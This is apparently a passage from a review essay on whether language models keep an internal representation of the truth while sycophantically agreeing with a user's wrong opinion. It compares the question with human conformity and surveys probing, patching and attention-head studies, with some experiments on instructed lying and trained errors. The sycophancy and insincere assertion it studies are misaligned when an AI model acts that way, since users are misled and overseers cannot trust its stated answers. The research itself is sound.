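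Later models answer such questions far better, so the point about chance-level answers is dated, but the doubt about what a probe detects still applies. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) concludes that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge rather than whether its output is true. If so, a probe that separates familiar statements from unfamiliar ones could look like a truth detector as long as the true statements were also the familiar ones.

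### Altered representation

The user's remark may change what the model represents as true. If so, the model answers "Sydney" because it represents Sydney as the capital in this conversation, and it is neither lying nor overriding anything. The probe and the answer appear to disagree because the researcher has measured the model at two different points, such as before and after the remark, or at an early layer and at the output.

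Goldstein and Levinstein consider a radical version of this idea, in which each session with a model produces a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. If the agent in one session says "Canberra" and the agent in another says "Sydney", they would disagree as two people do, and neither would be inconsistent.

The best argument for altered representation is that a user's opinion is evidence. Suppose a model gives Canberra a probability of 70 per cent, and users who choose between two options are right 80 per cent of the time. After a user backs Sydney, the probability of Canberra should be

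(0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) ≈ 0.37.

The model should now answer "Sydney". But if it had started 99 per cent confident in Canberra, the same calculation would leave it about 96 per cent confident. So sensible updating can explain why a model changes its answer when it was unsure, but not when it was nearly certain. In the second case, the remark would have to change the representation in some less reasonable way. Ren and colleagues tried to rule this out in their benchmark by excluding prompts that claim, for instance, that new evidence supports the falsehood.

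### What each reading predicts

The readings make different predictions about what happens after the model answers "Sydney". The later task in the table could be planning a visit to Australia's parliament in the same conversation.

| Test | Overridden seeming | Insincere assertion | No second verdict | Altered representation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe score just before the answer | Favours Canberra | Favours Canberra | Depends on the probe and the wording | Favours Sydney |
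| Strengthening the signal for Canberra | Can restore "Canberra" | Changes little, since the model already believes it | Has no systematic effect | Can restore "Canberra" |
| Later task that depends on the capital | Follows Sydney, if the answer was a judgement | Follows Canberra once pretending brings no benefit | Follows neither reliably | Follows Sydney |
| Questions on which the disagreement appears | Includes ones the model normally gets right with confidence | Includes ones the model normally gets right with confidence | Mostly ones on which the probe or the answer is near even odds | Mostly ones on which the context could pass for evidence, if the model updates sensibly |

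Strengthening the signal cannot by itself distinguish an overridden seeming from an altered representation, because it may restore the right answer in either case. Millière and Buckner describe a test that also examines the original state. Suppose a model uses a plural verb with a singular subject. If a probe finds that the activations represent the subject as plural, and changing them to singular corrects the verb, that is good but not conclusive evidence that a false representation caused the error. If the probe finds that the original activations represent the subject as singular, the error has some other cause. The same test can be used for the example of capitals.

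If strengthening the signal does not change the answer, the signal may have no influence on it. In that case, a philosopher who thinks that seemings are inclinations would not count the signal as a seeming, because it would not incline the model toward any answer.

More than one reading may be partly true of the same answer. In the invented example, the user's remark lowered the probe's score from 2.2 to 1.4 and also added 3 points in favour of Sydney. If the later layers add these numbers, 0.8 of the 3.8-point swing comes from a weaker signal for Canberra and the other 3 points come from the support for Sydney that outweighs it. A real experiment should therefore measure how much each effect contributes.

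### Yielding to a majority

Experiments on people show how one wrong answer can have several causes. In *Studies of Independence and Conformity*, Asch (1956) asked 123 male students to say which of three lines was as long as a standard line. Each student sat in a group whose other members all gave the same wrong answer on some rounds. Without such pressure, people made mistakes less than 1 per cent of the time, according to Simply Psychology's *Asch Conformity Experiment*. In the group, many students gave the majority's answer at least some of the time, and Asch interviewed them afterwards to find out why.

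He sorted their reactions by what the majority had distorted. For a few students it was perception. They insisted to the end that the lines they chose had looked right, which is the human counterpart of altered representation. For others it was judgement, and they concluded that their own eyes must be wrong. One of them, who gave ten wrong answers, said he had tried to make the majority's lines look right but they still looked wrong, which makes his case an overridden seeming. For a third group it was only action. They saw that the majority was wrong and went along with it anyway, as an insincere speaker would.

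In the interviews, Asch asked 58 students how often they had answered against their own first choice. Nearly all of those who had yielded gave too low a number, by an average of four. Asch thought most of them were unwilling to admit how often they had yielded. A model's report about its own lying could be similarly unreliable, since the training that makes it agree with users may also affect what it says about having agreed.

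People can also sense that an answer is wrong without having a better one. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs 10 cents, though the right answer is 5. Wim De Neys, Sandrine Rossi and Olivier Houdé reported in 2013 that people who got a problem of this kind wrong were less confident in their answer than in their answer to a similar problem with no tempting wrong answer. They had apparently detected some conflict.

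This result makes it harder to choose between overridden seeming and no second verdict. Someone can feel uneasy about "10 cents" without having "5 cents" in mind. But a classifier that measured her unease could predict fairly well whether her answer was correct. On a question with only two options, it would even seem to reveal a preference for the right one, since doubt about one option counts in favour of the other. A probe that recovers the correct answer from a model may have detected only this kind of doubt.

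### Does it matter which side is true?

If the internal signal is the seeming and the stated answer is the judgement, the model's seeming is true and its judgement is false, which is the reverse of Mira's case.

This does not disqualify the comparison. Suppose a printer has made one of Mira's lines slightly longer by mistake, and her ruler is faulty. She measures the lines, concludes that they are equal, and still sees one as longer. Her seeming is now true and her judgement is false, but her state of mind is the same as in the original case. If the original was a persisting seeming, so is this one. Asch's student with the ten wrong answers is a real example, because the lines still looked to him as they were after he decided to distrust his eyes.

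Mira had good reason to accept her measurement, while a user's bare opinion is a poor reason for a model's answer. This difference concerns the quality of the reasons, not which side is true. Mira was right to accept her measurement even when the ruler was faulty, provided she had no way of knowing about the fault. A person who gives up a clear memory because a stranger contradicts him has still made a judgement, though a bad one, and a model that answers for a poor reason may have done the same.

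The reversal also comes partly from the way researchers look for these cases. They train truth probes on statements labelled true or false, and so select for signals that favour correct answers. But they identify Mira's seeming by asking her how the lines look, whatever their real lengths. The closest model counterpart of her case would be a signal that favoured a popular misconception while the model stated the fact. A truth probe that picked up such a signal would give the wrong label, and the researcher would probably record this as a probe error. The known examples, which have a true signal and a false answer, are therefore weak evidence about how common the opposite pattern is.

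### Could the pull towards the user be the seeming?

If we swap the roles, the pull towards the user's answer is the seeming and the signal for the correct answer is the judgement. The seeming is then false and the judgement true, as in Mira's illusion.

But unlike Mira, who states her judgement despite how the lines look, the model would be stating the seeming and ignoring its judgement. People can also have a persisting seeming and, in a careless moment, give in to it. The physicists who accepted, under time pressure, that moss forms around rocks to stop soil erosion presumably knew better. So the difference in behaviour does not rule out the comparison.

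A bigger difficulty is that the pull may not represent anything about Australia. The model can be pulled towards agreeing with the user without it seeming true to the model that Sydney is the capital. In the invented model, the number that caused the switch tracked whichever option the user had backed. The students who knowingly went along with Asch's majority felt the same sort of pull. They were inclined to say that the wrong line matched, even though it did not look that way to them.

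The inclination view of seemings does not remove this difficulty, because it concerns inclinations to believe, and an inclination to say something is not an inclination to believe it. To support the opposite mapping, a researcher would have to show that the user's remark makes the model represent "Sydney is the capital" as true to some extent while a separate state still represents it as false. Such a case would combine altered representation with conflict, and a probe trained only on plain questions could easily miss it.

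### Which state is the model's judgement?

Both mappings assume that the model has made a judgement. Philosophers face a related problem with people whose words and conduct conflict. In *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief*, Schwitzgebel (2017) describes Daniel, a graduate student who sincerely says that low-paid workers deserve as much respect as lawyers and professors, but who defers to people who look successful and is condescending to restaurant staff when he tries to be nice. *Intellectualists* hold that Daniel believes what he sincerely endorses. *Pragmatists* hold that full belief also requires living accordingly. Schwitzgebel, a pragmatist, treats Daniel as an in-between case, like the person who professes racial equality.

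Marley-Payne rejects intellectualism in *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*, but he identifies one of its attractions. Beliefs are intelligent states, and it can seem that only the processes behind speech and conscious thought are sophisticated enough to produce them. An intellectualist might therefore take the stated answer as the model's judgement, since it is the closest thing a model has to an endorsement.

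That would be too quick, because intellectualists tie belief to *sincere* assent, and the overridden-seeming and insincere-assertion readings disagree about whether the answer is sincere. Daniel's endorsement is also more stable than a sycophantic answer, since he sticks to it when his uncle objects. A model that says "Canberra" to one user and "Sydney" to the next, depending on what each has just said, does not endorse either answer in the way Daniel endorses his.

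A pragmatist would consider the model's behaviour as a whole. If it treats Canberra as the capital in nearly every conversation and says "Sydney" only to users who said it first, it comes close to believing that Canberra is the capital. In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, Schwitzgebel argues that what a subject believes depends entirely on its actual and potential behaviour and its conscious experience. On this view, a probe can give evidence of how a model would behave in other circumstances, but it cannot reveal a belief that would never affect behaviour.

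Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Against dispositionalism*, take the rival view that beliefs are relations to structured mental representations. Such a relation counts as a belief because of how the subject acquires, stores and changes it. This leaves more room for a hidden belief, but a high probe score alone would not establish one. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, set four criteria for a belief-like representation. It should track the truth, be consistent with the model's other representations, take the same form across topics, and guide what the model outputs. The signal for Canberra does not determine the output when the model answers "Sydney", so it would most plausibly meet the last criterion by guiding the model's answers in other cases, or by at least making "Sydney" less likely in this one.

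Hofweber, Hase and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, propose instead that the probabilities a model gives to its next tokens determine how strongly it believes something. If one applies this within the conversation, the model's belief in Canberra in the invented example fell from 90 to 17 per cent, and only the altered representation reading can be correct. That seems to settle by definition what the experiments are supposed to find out. The philosophers Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street also object, as Millière and Buckner report, that no reliable rule leads from the probability of a string of tokens to a degree of belief in what the string means. The model's probability of writing "Sydney" may partly reflect its tendency to repeat the user's word.

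These are all accounts of belief, whereas a judgement is an act. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that a model's weights hold its standing representations and its activations hold its current ones. A probe reads activations, so it detects at least a current state. But seemings are current states too, so a score in favour of Canberra doesn't show whether the model has settled the question or is merely drawn to that answer. The comparison also assumes a single subject. If the activations belong to the network and the answer belongs to a character it is playing, the two could differ without anyone having overridden or hidden anything.

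We can tell a judgement from a seeming by what the subject does next. Once Mira has judged the lines equal, she will cut two pieces of string to the same length to match them, even though one line still looks longer. Likewise, a model's judgement is most plausibly the state that its later steps rely on. If the model says "Sydney" and then plans the visit to parliament there, that is evidence that the stated answer is its judgement. If it books the hotel in Canberra instead, that is evidence for the internal signal. If its plans follow neither city consistently, it may not have made a judgement at all.

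## Does the correct answer survive a user's mistaken opinion?

Two of the four readings, overridden seeming and insincere assertion, imply that the model still represents Canberra as the capital while it says "Sydney", whereas altered representation implies that it doesn't. Experiments seem to disagree on this point. Researchers who track the correct option through the layers of a model that gives in to the user mostly find that it never becomes the leading option. One researcher looked instead for a signal that marks the user's claim as false, and found it in all twelve models examined.

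### The correct option, layer by layer

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, gave seven models with roughly 7 billion weights each questions from MMLU, a standard set of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. They asked each question plainly, then again with a line such as "I believe the right answer is B", which always named a randomly picked wrong option. The models chose that option 63.7 per cent of the time on average, with rates for individual models from 46.6 to 95.1 per cent.

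This rate measures how often the models agreed with the user, not how often they gave up a correct answer. A model that ignored the user and guessed would agree 25 per cent of the time, and some of the seven were weak models from 2022 and 2023 that had few correct answers to give up.

Two further results suggest that the models weren't treating the user's opinion as evidence. Only one of the seven models, Pythia 6.9B, agreed more often with a user who claimed to be an expert in the subject than with one who claimed to be a beginner, and the difference was about 7 percentage points. But agreement was about 14 points higher on average when the expert spoke in the first person ("I believe") than when the prompt reported the same expert's view in the third ("they believe"). Someone weighing evidence would trust the expert more than the beginner and wouldn't care about the pronoun. So sensible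 updating, which would be the strongest reason to think the opinion altered the models' internal representations, explains their behavior poorly.

The comparison with a confident reasoner may fit stronger models better. In *Confident but Conflicted*, Qi and Lerman (2026) asked four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, to rate 12 health claims. They then challenged each rating with a counter-claim from a source whose authority ranged from that of an anonymous Reddit user to that of the World Health Organization. When the evidence was weak, more authoritative sources changed the ratings more. All four models hardly changed their ratings of clearly false claims, which is how a confident reasoner should behave.

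To see when the preference for the user's option arises, Wang and colleagues applied the logit lens to each layer and turned the four options' logits into a *decision score*:

DS(x) = (logit of x − lowest logit) / (highest logit − lowest logit).

Suppose that at some layer the logits for A, B, C and D are 4, 5, 1 and 2. If A is correct and the user favors B, the correct option scores (4 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.75 and the user's option scores 1. The option with the highest logit always scores 1 and the one with the lowest always scores 0, however small the gap between them, so the score measures an option's standing relative to the others, not the model's confidence.

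In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, neither option stood out in layers 1 to 10. Between layers 16 and 19, the correct option rose when Wang and colleagues asked the question plainly, but the user's option rose when they included the user's opinion. The user's option was dominant by about layer 19. They write that with an opinion present "the model never establishes a strong preference for the correct answer". On this evidence, the preference for the truth doesn't form, although their title and abstract describe truth as overridden.

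The evidence has two gaps. The curves average over questions without separating those on which Llama adopted the user's mistaken opinion, those on which it kept the correct answer and those it could never answer. The logit lens can also miss information that is not yet in the form of an answer. Wang and colleagues also copied activations between the two kinds of run, which changed how often the models agreed with the user. But in Llama they did this at layer 32, the last layer, where the model has finished computing its answer, so the swap could not show where the wrong answer came from.

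### A signal that the user is wrong

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) tested twelve models from five companies, ranging from 1.5 to 72 billion weights. It used a different prompt: "I believe the answer to [question] is [answer]. Am I correct?" Half of the users' answers were right and half were wrong. Separately, Pandey asked the models whether various statements were true or false.

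Pandey ranked every attention head twice, first by how much its average output differed between wrong and right opinions, then by how much it differed between false and true statements about other facts. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 208 heads, the top 15 in each ranking had 13 heads in common, whereas unrelated rankings would share about one (15² / 208 ≈ 1.1). Across the twelve models, the rankings shared between 40 and 87 per cent of their top heads.

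The signals were also similar. Pandey trained a probe to separate wrong opinions from right ones, then used it to separate false statements from true ones. Performance was measured by AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random false statement above a random true one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The probe reached 0.83 on Gemma-2-2B, 0.84 on Mistral-7B and 0.85 on Qwen3-8B, but only 0.61 on the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B.

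The signal also affected the model's answers. Silencing the 13 shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised its agreement with wrong opinions from 28 to 81 per cent, while its accuracy on true-or-false questions went from 69 to 70. Something in these heads had been making the model less likely to agree. This meets one condition for a persisting seeming, that the state inclines the subject to assent to its content. The steady accuracy is harder to interpret. Pandey concludes that the heads control deference and not knowledge. But if they detect false claims, silencing them should make the model worse at judging statements false. Perhaps other heads duplicate their work, or perhaps they contribute something closer to a tendency to disagree.

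The heads' effect on agreement also varies between models. Qwen3-8B agreed with every wrong opinion in the test set, and silencing its shared heads lowered the rate by 61 percentage points, so those heads supported agreement in that model. In Llama 3.1 70B, neutralising the 57 shared heads changed agreement no more than neutralising random heads did. Ablating the whole direction that separates wrong from right opinions had a larger effect, raising agreement by 10.5 percentage points in that model and from 10.5 to 100 per cent in Gemma-2-27B.

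Pandey then compared Llama 3.1 70B with Llama 3.3 70B, which Meta built from the same pretrained weights with newer posttraining:

| | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with wrong opinions | 39% | 3.5% |
| Top heads shared between the two rankings | 57 of 72 | 51 of 72 |
| Rise in agreement when the direction is ablated | 10.5 points | 27 points |

The newer model had more room to rise, but that doesn't explain the whole difference. Ablation produced 17 per cent of the possible increase in the older model (10.5 of 61 points) and 28 per cent in the newer one (27 of 96.5). Pandey's own training experiment also shows that a model can become far less sycophantic without gaining or losing whatever the probe detects. After training on 1,000 pairs of replies that favoured correcting the user, Mistral-7B's agreement fell from 28 to 2 per cent, while the probe's AUROC barely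 changed, from 0.844 to 0.836.

### Lies and matters of taste

A third task, in which Pandey told seven models to lie and supplied the false answer they should give, appears to support the insincere-assertion reading. The heads that mattered most in this task overlapped with the sycophancy heads by 25 to 74 per cent, and the rankings of all heads correlated at 0.73 to 0.93. In Gemma-2-2B and the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4, the effects of single connections between heads correlated above 0.97 across the tasks.

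However, the same heads are involved when a model honestly judges a false statement. Each task has a false claim in its prompt, so we would expect this overlap if the heads respond to false claims. The overlap doesn't show that a sycophantic model intends to mislead anyone. Pandey defines "lying" here as a signal that distinguishes true from false assertions, which doesn't include intent.

A fourth task used claims with no correct answer, such as "Pineapple belongs on pizza". Agreeing and disagreeing with these involved many of the same heads, but the heads wrote in a direction nearly at right angles to the one for facts. This helps Pandey's case, because a general tendency to agree should produce the same direction for opinions as for facts.

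Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, found that whether giving in to a user looks the same internally on matters of fact and matters of opinion depends on the model. They collected replies of both kinds in which a model either gave in to pushback or stood firm, and trained a probe on each kind. In Gemma-3-12B, each probe worked nearly as well on the other kind, with AUROCs of 0.87 and 0.91. In Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROCs were only 0.70 and 0.61. So in Gemma-3-12B the difference between giving in and standing firm is much the same whether or not there is a fact at stake, and a probe for that difference would not show whether the model still represents the correct answer. But Baez and colleagues read activations at the end of the reply, when the model had already given in or stood firm, whereas Pandey read them before the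 reply began.

### Was the signal there when the model gave in?

Pandey concludes that the models register the user's error and agree anyway. This conclusion holds only if the signal is present when the model agrees. But Pandey computed the direction by averaging over all the wrong-opinion prompts, regardless of how the model answered.

Gemma-2-2B corrected the user on 72 per cent of such prompts, and these corrections alone could produce a high average error signal. Suppose a signal equals 1 whenever the model corrects the user and 0 whenever it gives in. Its average over wrong opinions would be 0.72, well above its value for right opinions, and a researcher would find a robust error signal even though it was missing from every sycophantic answer. When Pandey passed the direction through Gemma's unembedding, one end favoured words like "none" and "neither" and the other favoured "yep" and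 "agreed", so part of the signal could reflect that the model is about to say "no".

Only one of Pandey's analyses separates the prompts by outcome. It applies the logit lens to three models to measure how strongly each layer favours correcting the user, then compares prompts on which the model resisted the user's mistaken opinion with those on which it went along with it. In Gemma-2-2B, the gap between the two groups peaked at 20.1 in layer 19 of 26 and fell to 8.9 by the final layer. Mistral-7B showed a similar peak, while in Llama 3.1 70B the gap was largest at the final layer. Pandey interprets a peak in the middle layers as a sign that the model computes the right answer and then overrides it, as Halawi and colleagues had reported for false examples.

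A gap can't show this by itself. A difference of 20 could come from scores of +25 when the model held firm and +5 when it gave in, with the correct reply leading in both cases. It could also come from +15 and −5, in which case the correct reply never led when the model gave in. If anything, the pattern counts against Pandey's conclusion. If the model first detects the error and only later overrides it, the two groups should look alike in the middle layers and separate towards the end.

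The best evidence for Pandey's view comes from Qwen3-8B, because it agreed with 100 per cent of the wrong opinions in the test set. The probe's training prompts used the same wording, so Qwen probably agreed with nearly all of the wrong opinions there too. Yet the probe learned to tell wrong opinions from right ones, and it could also tell false statements from true ones, with an AUROC of 0.85. The probe can't have done this by detecting that Qwen was about to disagree, because Qwen hardly ever did. It may still be responding to something that accompanies falsehood, such as an unfamiliar pairing of question and answer. But at least in this model, some trace of the error was very likely present when it agreed with the user.

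Vennemeyer and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, looked for separate directions for sycophantic agreement, where the user is wrong, and genuine agreement, where the user is right. According to Baez and colleagues' summary, Vennemeyer's team could strengthen or weaken either one without the other. If a model that gives in were simply agreeing, with no trace of the error, the two directions should have been the same.

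The materials limit what we can conclude. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), who reuse them in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, give the example of a professor who believes that Bishkek is in Germany and asks where the model believes it is. The data contain both a reply that agrees with the professor and one that says Kyrgyzstan. The model would have given only one of these replies on its own, so for at least one of them, the activations show how it processes text it would not have produced. A false sentence in the reply might be enough to separate the two kinds of agreement.

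### Where the opinion enters

*Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) avoided the averaging problem by keeping only questions that the model could answer but got wrong after a user stated a wrong opinion. The study started with 2,476 MMLU questions in science, medicine and engineering, and used three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. To show that it knew an answer, a model had to give it when asked plainly, and keep choosing the right content when the experimenters swapped the letters or the texts of two options. Llama 3.1 8B switched to a wrong answer on 32.8 per cent of the questions that passed these tests. This is a better estimate than 63.7 per cent of how often a mistaken opinion displaces something a model knows, though it counts a question if any of three wrong opinions made the model switch.

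In logit-lens readings, each of Llama's four options had a probability near 25 per cent up to layer 16, and the user's option pulled ahead from layer 17. The correct option was never the most probable, so Wang and colleagues' observation holds on the questions that matter here.

To find influences that the lens would miss, Chen and colleagues turned to patching. At one layer at a time, they copied the last token's activation from the plain run into the run with the opinion, and measured how much of the original answer came back. Let Δ be the logit of the plain run's answer minus the logit of the answer that replaced it. The *normalised logit difference* is

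(Δ after patching − Δ with the opinion) / (Δ when asked plainly − Δ with the opinion).

In the invented example, Canberra led Sydney by 2.2 when the researcher asked plainly and trailed by 1.6 after the user's remark. Patching the third number gave Canberra a lead of 1.4, reversing 79 per cent of the drop, for a score of (1.4 + 1.6) / (2.2 + 1.6) ≈ 0.79. A patch that did nothing would score 0, and one that fully restored the original lead would score 1.

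For comparison, they used a run in which the model's answer changes for a good reason. This run had no opinion, and two options had swapped letters, so if Canberra moves from A to B, the correct answer becomes "B". Patching the plain activation into this run had almost no effect before layer 17 and a large effect from layer 17 on, so that is where the model retrieves its answer. In the run with the opinion, patching began to work around layer 12. The last position therefore contains something that will lead to the wrong answer several layers before any option is ahead.

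Chen and colleagues next patched individual attention heads. A small set of early heads, which they call *opinion heads*, mattered only when the prompt contained an opinion. A set of later heads, the *answer retrieval heads*, mattered in both comparisons. They then trained probes on each head's output. When the prompt contained the opinion, the opinion heads strongly encoded the user's answer and did not strongly encode the correct one. The answer retrieval heads encoded the correct answer when the prompt contained no opinion and the user's answer when it did.

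The early heads seem to carry a pointer to whichever option the user has chosen. They worked almost unchanged when the user described an option without naming it, for instance calling hydrogen "the lightest and most abundant element". When Chen and colleagues transplanted a head's output into an unrelated question, where the option it pointed to was gone, an opinion head raised the first question's wrong answer only about a fifth as much as a retrieval head did. This matches the suspicion that the pull towards the user's answer represents only which option the user has backed, and nothing about Australia.

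After retrieval, however, the heads that would have delivered "Canberra" deliver "Sydney" in the same way, with nothing to mark it as second best. In these heads, this looks more like an altered representation than an overridden seeming. Chen and colleagues did not probe the rest of the residual stream for the correct answer, so it might persist in parts of the network that these heads don't affect.

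In Llama 3.1 8B, the ten strongest opinion heads had more than twice the effect after posttraining (0.116, against 0.051 in the pretrained version), while the retrieval heads hardly changed. This is consistent with the idea that posttraining adds deference and leaves factual knowledge largely unchanged.

### "That is wrong" and "the answer is Canberra"

Pandey and Chen et al. can both be right because they gave their models different tasks. Pandey's user asks "Am I correct?", so the model only has to judge a claim. Chen et al. ask the model to name an option, and they start its reply for it with "I believe the answer is (".

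It is easier to recognise a wrong answer than to know the right one. Someone who grew up in Sydney may be certain that it isn't Australia's capital without knowing which city is. Rejecting one of two options identifies the answer, but rejecting one of four leaves the other three with a one-third chance each, if one knows nothing else. So a model could register that the user's claim is wrong and still retrieve no answer other than the one the user suggested.

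The layers involved don't rule this out. Pandey's probe read Mistral-7B at layer 27 of 32, well after layer 18, where Chen and colleagues place retrieval in a later version of the same model. The same late activation could therefore contain both an error signal and a retrieved wrong answer. Running Pandey's probe on Chen and colleagues' questions would test this directly, because the model had shown it could answer all of them before it agreed with the user's mistaken opinion.

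If the probe still fired, the surviving state would resemble the unease of people who answer "10 cents" to the bat-and-ball problem. It would represent the user's answer as false, even though the model had said it was true. But this state would contain much less information than the seeming that Canberra is the capital, and a researcher would need other evidence to pick the correct option from four.

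Chen and colleagues make a related criticism of how Pandey chose heads. Both of Pandey's prompts contain an opinion, one right and one wrong. Subtracting one from the other cancels the model's general response to opinions and leaves only the difference between truth and falsehood. The heads that stand out therefore probably reflect truthfulness, and may not be the ones that make the model agree with a wrong opinion. This weakens Pandey's conclusion that the heads that detect a false claim also drive agreement with it. It doesn't weaken the narrower claim that an error signal exists, since anyone looking for a surviving seeming is looking for a signal about truth.

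### An answer the model could still have found

The correct answer can also survive in the sense that the model would have retrieved it if the opinion had not pre-empted it. Chen and colleagues silenced single opinion heads while the opinion stayed in the prompt. Silencing one head made Llama correctly answer up to 44 per cent of the questions it had just got wrong, and lowered its accuracy on plain questions by at most 6 points. In the other two models, silencing the best single head corrected 16 and 18 per cent of the wrong answers, because the opinion's effect was spread across more heads.

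Silencing an attention head adds no information to the model. When the model then says "Canberra", it must have drawn the answer from its own weights and the same prompt that had led it to say "Sydney". The user's opinion had therefore led the model away from the correct answer without erasing the information needed to produce it.

Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, found a similar result with longer attempts at persuasion. They placed a paragraph arguing for a wrong option before the question, in models from four families. In each model, a few middle-layer attention heads determined the answer by copying whichever option they attended to. In examples where the paragraph had changed Llama's answer, they restored only one such head's attention pattern, without changing what it would copy from each position. The probability of the correct option rose by 42 points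 on average, almost as much as the 47 points from restoring the head's entire output, so the correct option was still available to copy.

They also trained probes on the activations at the options' own tokens, and these could separate the correct option from the one the paragraph promoted. The model may still mark the correct option as correct, but a probe could also separate the two by which one the paragraph was about, without any information about truth.

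The two accounts differ in a way that matters for the choice of reading. In Chen and colleagues' account, the opinion acts at the last position by changing what the model looks for, which is more like distracting a person from what she knows. In Sun and colleagues' account, the paragraph changes the representations of the options themselves, by raising a feature on the promoted option that attracts the attention heads that decide the answer. This is more like altering how the options strike a person. A bare opinion and a page of argument may well work differently, and neither group tested the other's prompts.

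An answer that the model could have retrieved but didn't resembles a standing belief, like Mira's belief about the lines while she is asleep. A persisting seeming is one she still has while she judges it misleading. When Llama's answer follows a user's mistaken opinion, the model probably retains the correct capital in roughly the way Mira retains her belief while asleep. The evidence that Canberra is also active in some form at that moment is much weaker.

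Most of this evidence comes from models with fewer than 10 billion weights, and larger models may work differently. Pandey found that at 70 billion weights, the peak in the middle layers was gone and no small group of heads was indispensable.

### When the user only asks "Are you sure?"

A user can also express doubt without proposing an answer. The user then gives the model no false claim to detect and doesn't point it towards any option, so anything that survives must be the correct answer itself.

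Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, studied this in two small models, Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B. The questions came from TruthfulQA, which collects questions that people often answer with a misconception. After the model's first answer the user said "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" Gemma's answers then divided as follows:

| | Second answer correct | Second answer incorrect |
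|---|---|---|
| First answer correct | 31% | 21% |
| First answer incorrect | 11% | 36% |

Doubt led Gemma to abandon about 40 per cent of its correct answers (21 of 52) and to correct about 23 per cent of its incorrect ones (11 of 47). If the doubt had prompted it to check its work, it should have corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than it abandoned right ones.

Genadi and colleagues found a direction in certain attention heads that separates giving in to the user from keeping the original answer, and shifted activations along it while the model was answering. The share of correct answers that Llama abandoned fell from 51.7 to 25.0 per cent, and Gemma's from 40.7 to 34.4. They also shifted Gemma's activations along a truthfulness direction that other researchers had derived. This improved both the first and second answers, but did little to stop the model from switching. The two directions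 were slightly opposed on average, with a cosine of −0.22. If the model gave in only because its truth signal was weaker than its social one, strengthening the truth signal should have helped it keep its answer. Pandey attributes the poor match between the directions to differences in prompt format, which is possible, since the truthfulness direction comes from single questions and the other from conversations.

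In one of their examples, the question is whether *Tyrannosaurus* lived closer in time to *Stegosaurus* or to humans. Without the intervention, Gemma apologises and switches to *Stegosaurus*, which is wrong. With it, Gemma still says the user is absolutely correct to question it and apologises, but then repeats the right answer. Evidently, Gemma can respond deferentially without changing its answer.

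Chen and colleagues compared conversations in which the user only expressed doubt with similar ones in which the user proposed an answer. The two cases shared only four of their ten most influential early heads, compared with eight of ten when the researchers varied how the user stated an opinion. Some heads worked against the model changing its answer when the user proposed one, but contributed to the change when the user only expressed doubt. Several of these heads strongly encoded the correct answer after the doubt, and Chen and colleagues infer that the heads suppress it. They could test this in only two models, because Gemma-2-9B gave in to doubt alone on 0.8 per cent of questions, which left 12 examples.

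Of the results from these experiments, this comes closest to showing that the correct answer is active while the model moves away from it. A component that encodes an answer to suppress it also looks more like rejection than anything that happens after a user states an opinion, when the correct answer seems never to appear.

But the model had already written its first answer, and Chen and colleagues kept only conversations in which that answer was correct. The model's first answer and the correct answer were therefore always the same, so a head that encodes what the model said will look as if it encodes what is true. To separate the two, researchers could examine cases in which doubt leads a model to correct a mistake, like the 11 per cent in Genadi and colleagues' table. If the heads encode the mistaken first answer in those cases, they are tracking what the model said rather than what is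 true.

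## False examples, instructions to lie, and role-play: does the truth representation hold still?

Researchers have also tested models under stronger pressure than a user voicing a wrong opinion. They have shown models long lists of wrong answers, ordered them to lie, trained them to make mistakes on cue, and had them play characters with strange beliefs. Experiments of this kind in 2022 and 2023 mostly suggested that a model keeps an internal representation of the truth whatever answer it gives. In January 2026, a team at Google DeepMind reported conversations in which the representation flips along with the answer.

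### Finding truth without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for a truth direction without telling the probe which statements were true. They relied on a logical property of truth: of a statement and its negation, exactly one is true. For each yes-or-no question they wrote one text that ended in "Yes" and another that ended in "No", and recorded the model's activation for each. They then subtracted the average "Yes" activation from all the "Yes" texts and did the same for "No", so that the probe couldn't succeed just by recognising the last word. The probe turned each activation into a probability that the text was true. If p⁺ is the probability for the "Yes" text and p⁻ the one for the "No" text, training minimises the average over all questions of

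loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. On its own, it would let the probe give 0.5 to everything, so the second term penalises that. Suppose the question is whether Canberra is Australia's capital, and the probe gives "Yes" 0.9 and "No" 0.2. The loss is (0.9 − 0.8)² + 0.2² = 0.05. Giving 0.5 to both produces a loss of 0.25, and giving 0.9 to both produces 0.64 + 0.81 = 1.45. Swapping 0.9 and 0.2 leaves the loss at 0.05, so the method can divide the answers into two groups but doesn't show which group is true. Burns and colleagues scored the method using whichever labelling was more accurate.

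Across five models and ten sets of questions, the probe was right 71.2 per cent of the time on average, and the models' own answers were right 67.2 per cent of the time. Burns and colleagues then tried to mislead the models by putting a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one. This had little effect on most models. But the accuracy of UnifiedQA, a model built for answering questions, fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while the probe's accuracy on it went from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent.

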